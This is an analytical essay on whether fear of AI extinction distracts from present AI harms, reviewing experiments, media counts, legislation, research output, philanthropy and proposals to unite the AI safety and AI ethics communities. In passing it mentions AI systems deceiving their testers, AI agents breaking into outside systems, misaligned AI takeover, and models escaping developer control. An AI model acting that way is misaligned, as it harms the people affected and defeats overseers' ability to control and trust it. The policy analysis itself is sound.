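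The critics' best reply is that a belief can be both sincere and commercially useful. An executive may honestly believe that AI is dangerous and that the safest course is for their own company to build it first. The same executive may find the most profitable remedies the most convincing. Investors may hear a warning about powerful AI as a reason to buy shares, whatever the speaker intended. This argument does not require anyone to be lying, so evidence about what Amodei believed in 2013 does not refute it. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that people should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it.

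*Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) draws a comparison with the Civil Aeronautics Board, over which American airlines gained so much influence that it approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The dangers of flying were real, but established airlines still profited from a regulator that kept newcomers out. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) accepts that AI needs regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer companies. This could be true even if the fear is sincere.

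Alexander is right that a plot does not explain why people fear extinction, since the fear is older than the companies and common outside them. But the critics are right to examine who would benefit from each proposal. Making the largest developers accept outside testing mainly burdens the companies issuing the warnings, whereas the burden of an expensive licence to train even a small model falls mainly on their future competitors.

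### The complaint in the other direction

The AI ethics community complains in turn that the AI safety community dismissed mundane harms first. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI safety research has recognised various risks but has put existential and speculative ones ahead of those that are more immediate and fall unequally on different groups. This criticism is easier to defend when applied to the movement's funders and public statements than to its published research. In the review that Kasirzadeh described, very little of that research dealt explicitly with extinction.

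The more personal charge is that the AI safety community did not support people who got into trouble for raising mundane harms. The usual example is Google's firing of Gebru. Some effective altruists have since complained that few prominent members of their movement spoke up for her, and think this made the later hostility worse. Many people in AI ethics concluded that researchers who talked about protecting humanity would not defend a colleague. The two communities might have quarrelled anyway, since they disagreed about what AI could become.

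The argument for putting existential risk first does not justify that silence, because it is about scarce money and time, and a public statement of support takes very little of either. But a donor who gives $1 million to research on biased software can't give the same money to research on loss of control. A person who accepts all five premises can therefore consistently refuse the grant, but still has good reason to sign the letter and to admit that biased software does serious harm.

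## Whether attention to one concern takes from the other

Money spent on one concern cannot be spent on the other, but public worry, news coverage and lawmaking may not be limited in the same way. The distraction claim could therefore be true of only some resources.

Concern about extinction takes a resource away from mundane AI harms only if those harms would have received more of it had people cared less about extinction. Existential risk can receive a growing share of a resource without this being true, because the total may have grown or the increase may have come from subjects unrelated to AI.

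### Public worry

Researchers have tested the claim most directly for public worry. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

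One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. A second group read about present dangers, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. Not every experiment asked all three questions.

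If worry about catastrophe distracts the public from immediate harms, people who had just read about catastrophe should rate those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
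| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 in the first experiment was statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction claim. The only result that supports the claim, the drop of 0.42, narrowly missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, where the usual threshold is 0.05), and they could not replicate it in the third and largest experiment.

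The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than an existential disaster. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, even though one is the end of humanity, which suggests that they did not use the impact scale very literally.

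This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people less concerned about bias or job losses, but it covers one brief exposure, not years of headlines. The main questions also let people give every risk a high score, whereas a legislature can't put every bill first and a foundation can't fund every applicant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The tests that Hoes and Gilardi report also don't establish whether reading about bias makes people worry less about extinction.

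### Why worries about AI might go together

One reason to expect Hoes and Gilardi's result is that someone who learns a new reason to fear a technology doesn't usually find the old reasons less frightening. Many in the AI safety community therefore think that worries about AI are usually complements, meaning that more of one tends to bring more of the other. A person who reads that AI agents broke into outside companies' systems may worry more about both hackers and loss of control. Many remedies also help with both problems, or help with one without making the other worse.

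The argument has exceptions, and the people who make it mostly admit them. A fixed budget forces a choice. Some quick fixes work on today's systems but would fail on more capable ones, so effort spent on them may do nothing to reduce existential risk. Political opponents can also attack the least plausible-sounding danger on a list and ignore the rest, which gives campaigners a reason to keep their lists short.

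One concern can also hurt another by association. In 2025 some people worried about extinction complained that officials in Washington had begun to associate the word "safety" with the AI ethics community and would no longer listen to anyone who used it. If they were right, officials stopped listening to warnings about existential risk because they linked them to mundane harms, not because they lacked the attention for both.

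Some campaigners for a halt to AI development think that reducing existential risk also reduces mundane harms, but that the reverse is mostly untrue. A halt would also delay job losses and automated repression, they say, whereas a company could fix a biased model and carry on towards superintelligence. They are right about both examples, but their argument applies less to cyber defence, which could hinder both criminals and an escaped AI system.

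Arvind Narayanan, whose case for resilience appeared earlier, once accepted the distraction argument. He publicly withdrew it when Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, saying he had changed his mind more than a year before. He thought the argument was wrong about public policy as well as individual opinion, because the two communities had benefited from each other's efforts since 2023 even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

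### Press coverage and online attention

Press coverage is a more promising place to look for displacement, because newspapers have limited space and journalists have limited time. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned negative effects of AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes the two public statements of 2023 and the argument that followed.

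| Kind of risk | Share of articles that mention it |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About one article in 14 mentioned existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 versus 6.8 percent). Even if each of these articles had replaced one about a mundane harm, which is very unlikely, the loss would have been modest.

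The figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues used an AI model to sort the articles, and in a test it put about 15 percent of the harms into a plainly wrong category. They also could not collect most articles behind paywalls. A bigger limitation is that they report shares for the whole period, not how they changed over time, so a surge in the spring of 2023 could have displaced other stories for a few weeks without changing the overall shares much. A count of articles also doesn't distinguish a front-page story from a paragraph near the end of an article.

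*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of that surge, by Grunewald in 2023, as evidence against the distraction claim. Grunewald compared Google searches before, during and after the wave of news about extinction. People searched for AI ethics advocates and organisations about as often as before, or more often. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Narayanan, all critics of the technology industry, gained Twitter followers faster around that time.

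Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose, searches about copyright fell moderately, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by a similar amount. Grunewald assumes that nothing outside the model drives interest in both subjects at once, but concedes that this is unrealistic. The check covers only 2022 and 2023, and Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the AI safety community. It is useful mainly because Grunewald looked at the months when critics first made the distraction claim and found little sign that they were losing their audience.

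### Lawmakers' time

The early version of the claim by Richards and colleagues was about the limited number of laws that governments can pass. Swoboda and colleagues set out a fuller version and examine it step by step. Talk of existential risk supposedly has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they argue for regulating themselves.
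3. Companies steer public discussion towards the future.
4. Politicians write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

These effects are then supposed to draw effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of existential risk causes any of the four. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. They add that the effects, even if real, would not necessarily reduce work on present harms, since investors can fund that work too. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

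Their evidence that existential risk has not crowded other concerns out of lawmaking comes mostly from the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs, months after the statement on extinction. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

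The California example has since become weaker. Newsom signed a different bill on the most advanced AI, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York adopted its own law on such models the same year. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cites both laws as signs that policy has moved away from harms to the public and towards catastrophes. California has now legislated on both concerns, so acting on one did not prevent it from acting on the other. But neither Silva nor Swoboda and colleagues examine whether legislators would have passed more bills on discrimination or jobs if nobody had asked them for laws on advanced models.

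A broader count shows a different pattern from either side's examples. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. The documents most often covered security, reliability and failures of governance, and rarely covered environmental harm, the devaluation of human work, or dangers from many AI systems interacting. Researchers at MIT found much the same in a larger collection, where privacy and transparency were also among the five most common subjects and the concentration of power was among the five rarest.

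This pattern does not fit the distraction claim well. Privacy and transparency, long-standing demands of the AI ethics community, are covered well. Concentration of power and interacting AI systems, which worry many people in the AI safety community, are covered poorly. Jobs and the environment are also covered poorly, but security and reliability are more likely than extinction to have displaced them, since they fill far more pages. Hung and colleagues caution that general laws may already deal with a risk that AI documents leave out. They also count documents, which doesn't reflect the time spent on each one, since a committee can spend months on a single bill.

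In politics, one concern most clearly takes attention from another at an event with a fixed programme. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by late 2023. That November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that other international and national bodies were already dealing with bias, misinformation and automation. People who worked on those harms therefore got less time with the ministers who attended, though the division of labour may have been sensible.

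### Research effort

Silva gives the most detailed account of what AI safety researchers publish. Silva used language models to help sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics.

Only 246 of the safety papers, or 11 percent, mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Some of the missing research was presented as ethics, even though it found faults in safety measures. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models better behaved, worked badly for speakers of African American English.

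Safety papers about catastrophe are even rarer than those about people. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 28 are mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three quarters are about three technical subjects: interpreting what happens inside models, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and training them to behave as intended.

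Both figures have limits. Silva read only titles and abstracts, and defined safety so narrowly that most research on social bias counted as ethics from the start. Silva acknowledges this and so also checked the vocabulary of each abstract, whatever its category. Of 254 papers about race, three described racial harm in the language of safety. The figure of 28 probably understates how many researchers have catastrophe in mind, because someone may study a model's internals to detect future deception. The sample of ten conferences also leaves out work posted on the AI safety community's own forums and on company websites.

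Silva describes AI safety as "overshadowing AI ethics." The growth figures support this in one sense.

| Papers accepted at the ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |

Safety papers grew ten times as fast as ethics papers and overtook them in 2025. But ethics papers also rose, from 4.6 to 6.0 percent of all papers. Their number almost quadrupled, which would be unusual for a field that was losing researchers to a rival. The best evidence that safety displaced ethics comes from the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where ethics fell to 4.2 percent of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4 percent. Those seven still accepted 836 ethics papers that year, far more than all ten conferences did in 2020. The share of ethics papers may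 have fallen because of safety, or because the conferences accepted thousands more papers on neither subject.

Silva's evidence shows that safety research is narrow, but not that it has taken researchers away from ethics. The narrowness still matters because governments and companies rely on this research when they decide what to test. A regulator who adopts the field's standard tests may check a system thoroughly for harmful outputs without checking whether it treats Black patients worse.

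The case that attention to one concern takes from the other is stronger inside AI companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the research published by five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Company researchers increasingly worked on alignment and on testing models before release, and largely left bias to the universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance or copyright. No paper from either group dealt with people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

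Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect on both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, but they test neither explanation. Commercial incentives could account for most of the neglect. A company facing a lawsuit over an addictive product has an obvious reason not to publish research on addiction, whatever its staff believe about extinction, and alignment research makes products easier to sell. The universities' figure for the same subjects was only 6 percent, so the cause isn't confined to companies whose founders fear superintelligence. Records of hiring and budgets would be better evidence, because they could show direct displacement, such as a company closing a team that studied bias and giving its posts to a team that studied takeover.

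### Money and talent

Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to work on extreme AI risk by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. There is no equally good total for mundane harms, but some announcements allow a rough comparison.

| Funder | Concern | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Extreme risk | $330 million | Grants up to 2023 |
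| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | AI risk | More than $530 million | Spending since 2016, in Justen's later count |
| Ten American foundations | Current harms | More than $200 million | A joint pledge of November 2023, with no timetable |
| OpenAI Foundation | Both | More than $130 million | Resilience grants it was finalising in 2026 |

By these figures, one funder has spent more on existential risk than ten foundations together pledged for current harms. The comparison is loose because it sets money already spent against a pledge and leaves out universities, governments and AI companies. The figures are also old, so they can't establish which concern receives more today.

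A larger total for one concern doesn't mean that it took money from the other. Campos and Schiff explain that funders in this field habitually ask what would have happened without a grant. If ten teams are already pursuing an idea, paying an eleventh may change very little, because one of the others would probably have found the same result. Testing the distraction claim likewise requires asking whether Open Philanthropy's money would have gone to research on biased software without the fear of extinction. Open Philanthropy gives to a wide range of causes, so much of the money might have gone to something unrelated to AI.

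The foundations that support the AI ethics community are mostly different ones, and they kept funding it when extinction risk became news. In 2023 Ford and MacArthur, two of the largest, made major grants to organisations including the Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's institute, DAIR, some of them after the publicity that spring. The joint pledge of $200 million came in the same week as the Bletchley summit, so concern about existential risk may have prompted other funders to act. However, grant decisions can take many months, and 2023 was too early to detect a slow change of priorities.

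No statistics are needed to show that the claim holds for an individual donor. The OpenAI Foundation must divide its resilience budget among its four areas, so a larger grant for one leaves less for the others that year. People who fear extinction can complain about the money for young people as logically as child-safety campaigners can complain about the money for alignment.

Researchers' time is limited, as money is, and an engineer who spends the week on deceptive models can't spend it auditing hospital software. People who attended a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026 broadly agreed that their field was shorter of skilled people than of funds, which makes the choice harder. But few researchers seem to move between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that more than 80 percent of research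 collaborations stay within one community. Much of Open Philanthropy's money has also gone into fellowships and training for newcomers. If those newcomers would otherwise have taken ordinary jobs in technology, AI safety has recruited them at the expense of software companies rather than AI ethics, but nobody appears to have asked them what they would have done.

### What leaders of the AI safety community want more of

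The same competition goes on within the AI safety community. The Summit on Existential Security, held in February 2026, was an invitation-only event for people who lead or influence work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 percent.

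Respondents rated whether the community should put more or less into various risks, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They most clearly wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more or much more of this work, and the mean score was +0.78. Misaligned AI takeover, the risk the community first organised around, scored slightly below zero, at −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards putting more into it, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards putting in less.

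Survey respondents also chose up to three kinds of work they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and campaigns aimed at companies. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

Critics objected that the survey mostly reflected the organisers' own opinions, because they had invited people partly for sharing a certain outlook and because several essays on the reading list argued for paying more attention to human takeover. Critics also thought that some factions were poorly represented, including people close to Eliezer Yudkowsky and campaigners for a pause, who might have ranked misaligned AI much higher. One organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group but doubted that the essays had much influence, since many attendees had probably formed their views earlier and may have answered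 the survey before reading the essays.

The question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one risk meant less for another, while others may have wanted the whole field to grow and so favored increases for nearly everything. A score of −0.14 is therefore weak evidence that these leaders want to cut work on misaligned AI. It is no evidence that they think the work unimportant, because a person can believe a danger is the worst of all and still think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

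With those reservations, the survey is a sign that misaligned AI competes for this group's resources mainly with another existential risk, human takeover, rather than with fraud or bias. But a government that wanted to entrench itself would start with the mundane harms of surveillance and automated policing, which the AI ethics community has opposed for years, so shifting resources towards preventing human takeover could bring the two communities' work closer together.

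### Where the claim holds

The distraction claim holds where one person or organisation divides a fixed total, such as a foundation's annual budget, a researcher's working week or a summit's programme. It appears to be false for public worry, where the experiments found no consistent loss. Press coverage of existential risk was too small a share of the total to have displaced much. The claim remains unproven for legislatures, research fields and philanthropy as a whole, because their totals have been growing or are hard to measure, and nobody has shown that mundane harms would have received more if fewer people had feared extinction.

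Better evidence would have to come from the people who make the choices. Foundations could publish which proposals they rejected and what they funded instead. Legislative staff could say whether a bill on hiring software stalled because a bill on advanced models took its place on the calendar. Until then, the complaint is strongest when critics name a particular budget or agenda, because the people responsible can then defend the choice or change it.

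## What people with different worries can agree on

Two groups that compete for the same grant can still back the same law. How long their alliance lasts depends partly on why they formed it. They may share values, want the same measure for different reasons, trade support for each other's measures, or unite behind a term they understand differently.

### Four bases for an alliance

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an alliance of people who share the view that AI should be developed for the good of society. It would include people worried about biased sentencing software and people worried about superintelligence, but not those who build AI only because it is a fascinating problem.

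A value that broad doesn't tell anyone what to do first, and more precise values can divide people too. An alliance based on shared values therefore tends to break up when its members have to rank their projects. For example, if all lives count equally, racial bias in sentencing is plainly wrong. But Baum points out the irony that the same principle can lead a person to neglect sentencing and work on humanity's survival, if future lives count equally as well and there may be vastly more of them.

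In an incompletely theorised agreement, people support the same measure but disagree about the reasons for it. The term comes from constitutional law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example, because governments with very different beliefs accepted a list of rights without settling where rights come from. In AI, a consumer campaigner and an alignment researcher can both support a bill that requires companies to report serious incidents. The campaigner may want the reports so that victims can get redress, and the researcher may want them to learn whether models disobey.

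Such an agreement suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. It breaks down when circumstances change and people's different reasons lead them to support different measures. If chatbots stopped hurting users but got better at deceiving their testers, the campaigner might accept a lighter reporting rule just when the researcher wanted a stricter one. An agreement can also be too vague to be useful from the start, if people agree only that companies should develop AI "responsibly" and never say what that requires.

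People who trade support do not need to want the same measure. A child-safety group could lobby for audits of the most advanced models, which it cares little about, if an AI safety group lobbied for rules on companion chatbots in return. Baum mentions such trades as a normal part of politics but does not develop the idea. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, resembles a package of this kind. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it combined safety rules with plans for CalCompute, a public computing platform meant to make AI research safer and more equitable. There is no evidence that its supporters struck a bargain. Trades fail when one side gets its bill first and loses interest in the other's. Putting both measures into one bill prevents this, but it gives anyone who dislikes either measure a reason to vote against both.

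The fourth basis is confusion. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) describes an alliance whose members share a word but use it in different senses. Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, had spent about ten years asking people, mostly academics, how they could tell that they were conscious. In roughly thirty conversations, the answers included introspection, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, and knowing where one's limbs are. Most people seemed surprised to hear what others had said. Yet almost all of them valued whatever they had in mind, so they could agree that conscious beings matter.

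Critch calls this a conflationary alliance. It grows because each extra meaning of the shared term brings in more people. To keep it together, members have to avoid defining the term clearly, whether deliberately or out of habit, because a definition would split them into groups that value different things. The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, so they are weak evidence about what people mean by consciousness, but the idea of a conflationary alliance doesn't depend on them.

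Critch suggests that people may also be using "safety", "alignment", "fairness" and "justice" in this way, but doesn't argue for it. "Safety" is a good candidate. A parent, a network engineer and an alignment researcher could all sign a petition for safe AI and not realise that they wanted three different laws until a legislature drafted a definition. People in an incompletely theorised agreement at least know that they disagree, and they have settled on a text.

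### Proposals for bridging the divide

Academics began proposing ways to reconcile the two sides years before the 2023 quarrel. The proposals differ mainly in what the two sides would share: a value, knowledge, a vocabulary, a policy or an opponent.

Baum wanted people to stop dividing themselves into near-term and long-term camps and start asking whether AI researchers care about society at all. The two camps could then work together to make such concern normal among researchers, study technical problems that affect both present and future systems, and get people who understand AI into government. Baum would often start with near-term AI, because researchers and officials are more interested in it, and expected some of them to care about the far future later. This is practical advice, but an AI ethics researcher might reasonably see it as a way of recruiting people to someone else's cause.

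In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that people concerned with the long term should pay attention to today's issues, because the policies and working relationships that form around them could affect what happens later. They also argued that people concerned with the short term could benefit from the other side's work on forecasting and contingencies. Neither side has to change its priorities to accept this, which makes the proposal easy to agree with but limits what it can achieve.

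*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) tries to make disagreements clearer by replacing the near-term and long-term camps with four scales: how advanced the AI system is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. Its example of a muddled dispute is from 2016, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon. Their real disagreement was about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. The scales also reveal a neglected subject, the lasting effects of today's systems, such as injustice that becomes impossible to undo.

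If people followed this advice, conflationary alliances would have trouble surviving. A campaign might then lose some supporters early on, but it would lose them anyway once it had to write a bill.

Sætra and Danaher mention a suggestion by Stix and Maas that critics of existential risk could accept a politically convenient truce and pursue regulation where concerns overlap, for example on audits of algorithms and military uses of AI. Such an incompletely theorised agreement could also cover rules against AI disinformation and the covert manipulation of citizens. The main reason to seek one is that governments ignore experts who quarrel. In the early 2000s, a public feud among nanotechnology researchers gave their field a reputation for irreconcilable division. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete goals they all supported, and helped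 prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because those scientists already agreed that missile defences were dangerous, while the AI communities disagree about whether existential risk is real.

Sætra and Danaher recommend the methods companies use to manage risk. A chemical company may have one executive who worries about a spill next month and another who thinks the whole business is unsustainable, and a competent board plans for both. It places each risk on a chart by likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity. People using this method for AI would have to state their assumptions, including how likely they think extinction is, but they would still disagree about that number. Sætra and Danaher also doubt that everyone would take part. Emily Bender has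 said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and Timnit Gebru has linked their philosophy to eugenics.

The most ambitious argument for a coalition, made by some campaigners, is that both kinds of harm come from a handful of companies making decisions that affect everyone with almost no oversight. They say it doesn't matter politically whether those companies are building something stupid or something close to superintelligent, because the remedies are the same: slow or stop the race to more general systems, counter the hype, and make companies answer for damage. They conclude that the two communities should build one broad movement to curb the companies' power, even if they never agree about what AI will become.

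This works well for harms that follow directly from a company's choices, such as releasing an unsafe product. It works less well when a criminal misuses a downloaded model or a government builds its own surveillance system. It also requires many people in the AI safety community to campaign against their employers, or against a company they regard as the most responsible developer. And people who oppose the same company may still want different remedies. Someone who thinks Google is too powerful may want it to publish its models for everyone, which could horrify someone who fears that people would misuse them.

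### What the two research literatures share

Two recent studies mapped the research of both communities, and both found that the problems overlap far more than the people do.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. They selected these from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtering by keyword and then with a language model. They found that most collaborations stay within one field. They also measured how often a chain of co-authors linked a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, counting only authors with at least two of these papers. Chains of five steps or fewer linked 16.9 percent of such pairs, compared with 21.5 percent if the same people had been labelled at random.

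The two fields are separate, but Roytburg and Miller have weaker evidence that contact between them depends on a small elite. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88 percent of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was still 86 percent when field labels were assigned at random, so most of this concentration reflects how researchers collaborate in general. Half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that many already have some interest in each.

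In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety published up to July 2025. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences. The safety half included work posted online by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because that field has no major conference. One of the two researchers labelled the risks and remedies in each paper from its title and abstract. A language model then scored how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined ideas from both.

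By these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers did not engage with the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 presented both fields' concerns without examining the tension between them, 59 tried to bridge the fields, and 32 attacked the other side. Only 1.5 percent of ethics papers attacked safety, but that was about four times the rate at which safety papers attacked ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot detect refusal. A paper about cleaning up noisy data may omit discrimination and extinction because it has no particular reason to mention them. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

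The list of shared problems is more useful than the percentage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, usually with different approaches.

| Shared problem | What AI ethics research asks | What AI safety research asks |
|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | Can people understand and challenge a decision about them? | Can developers understand and control the system? |
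| Badly specified systems | Where do people and AI misunderstand each other? | Does the system do what its designers meant? |
| Unreliable tests | Do tests measure fairness? | Do tests detect misuse and dangerous abilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is accountable? | Is the system dependable throughout its life? |
| Secret training data | Did developers use private, stolen or abusive material? | What has the model memorised? |
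| Unfamiliar conditions | Does the system become unfair? | Does the system fail? |
| Malicious use | Who suffers from unethical commands and deepfakes? | How can developers stop attackers from getting around safeguards? |

Roytburg and Miller name two of the same overlaps. Ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study the inside of a model both work with systems whose inner workings they can't see. Demands for accountability also resemble research on "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems too complex for people to check unaided. They suggest a joint test that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to break its safeguards and treated different groups fairly.

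A joint test matters because a fix from one field can cause a problem that the other field is trying to solve. For example, filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying such conflicts systematically. They also recommend studying what tests can prove, how to govern open models, what happens when many AI systems interact, and how public oversight could restrain a race between developers.

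So far, the 59 papers that bridge the two fields mostly discuss values and governance, and researchers from the two sides have rarely built anything technical together. About 30 percent of the 59 deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of papers that don't engage with the other field. None of the 59 deals with making systems robust against attack, which a fifth of the other papers address.

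### Three state laws

Legislators have had more success than researchers. California, New York and Illinois have all adopted laws on the most advanced AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as built on the same core template. California's SB 53, the first of the three, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

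The people who supported SB 53 gave different reasons and did not have to persuade one another. Its three sponsoring organisations were Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power; Encode, which began as a youth movement; and the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks from advanced AI. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said in a California Senate press release that it would turn voluntary promises into a level playing field. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reported that Anthropic described it as a "trust but verify" approach that would keep laboratories accountable while they competed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reported that Governor Gavin Newsom supported it because other states could copy the law while there was no comprehensive federal one.

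New York's RAISE Act originally required outside audits as well, but legislators removed the requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a company can hardly avoid all of them.

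Most of the technology lobby fought the Illinois bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed with votes from both parties. This complicates the idea of one movement united against the AI companies, since two of the largest took the same side as their critics.

The laws are much closer to what the AI safety community wants than to what the AI ethics community wants. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as mass casualties or property damage that a model helps cause by assisting with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control. That definition would not cover a chatbot that harms one teenager or software that rejects Black job applicants. The auditors check only whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Illinois also took the power to regulate AI away from its cities and counties, which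 could frustrate people who want local rules on police surveillance.

People worried about mundane harms still get protected whistleblowers, a habit of reporting, and a profession of AI auditors whose duties a later law could widen. They can also seek laws of their own. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the year of SB 53. But the agreement would be harder to keep if Congress offered strong protection for children in return for cancelling state laws on advanced models, because a parents' group might welcome a deal that a group formed to prevent loss of control would consider disastrous.

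### Eight measures

The same test can be applied to other proposals by asking who benefits and who would object.

| Measure | Whom it serves now | What it does about existential risk | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Users, workers and regulators, if auditors must look for bias and unsafe products | Lets outsiders check safeguards against dangerous abilities and loss of control | Developers worried about cost and trade secrets; critics who expect paid auditors to be lenient |
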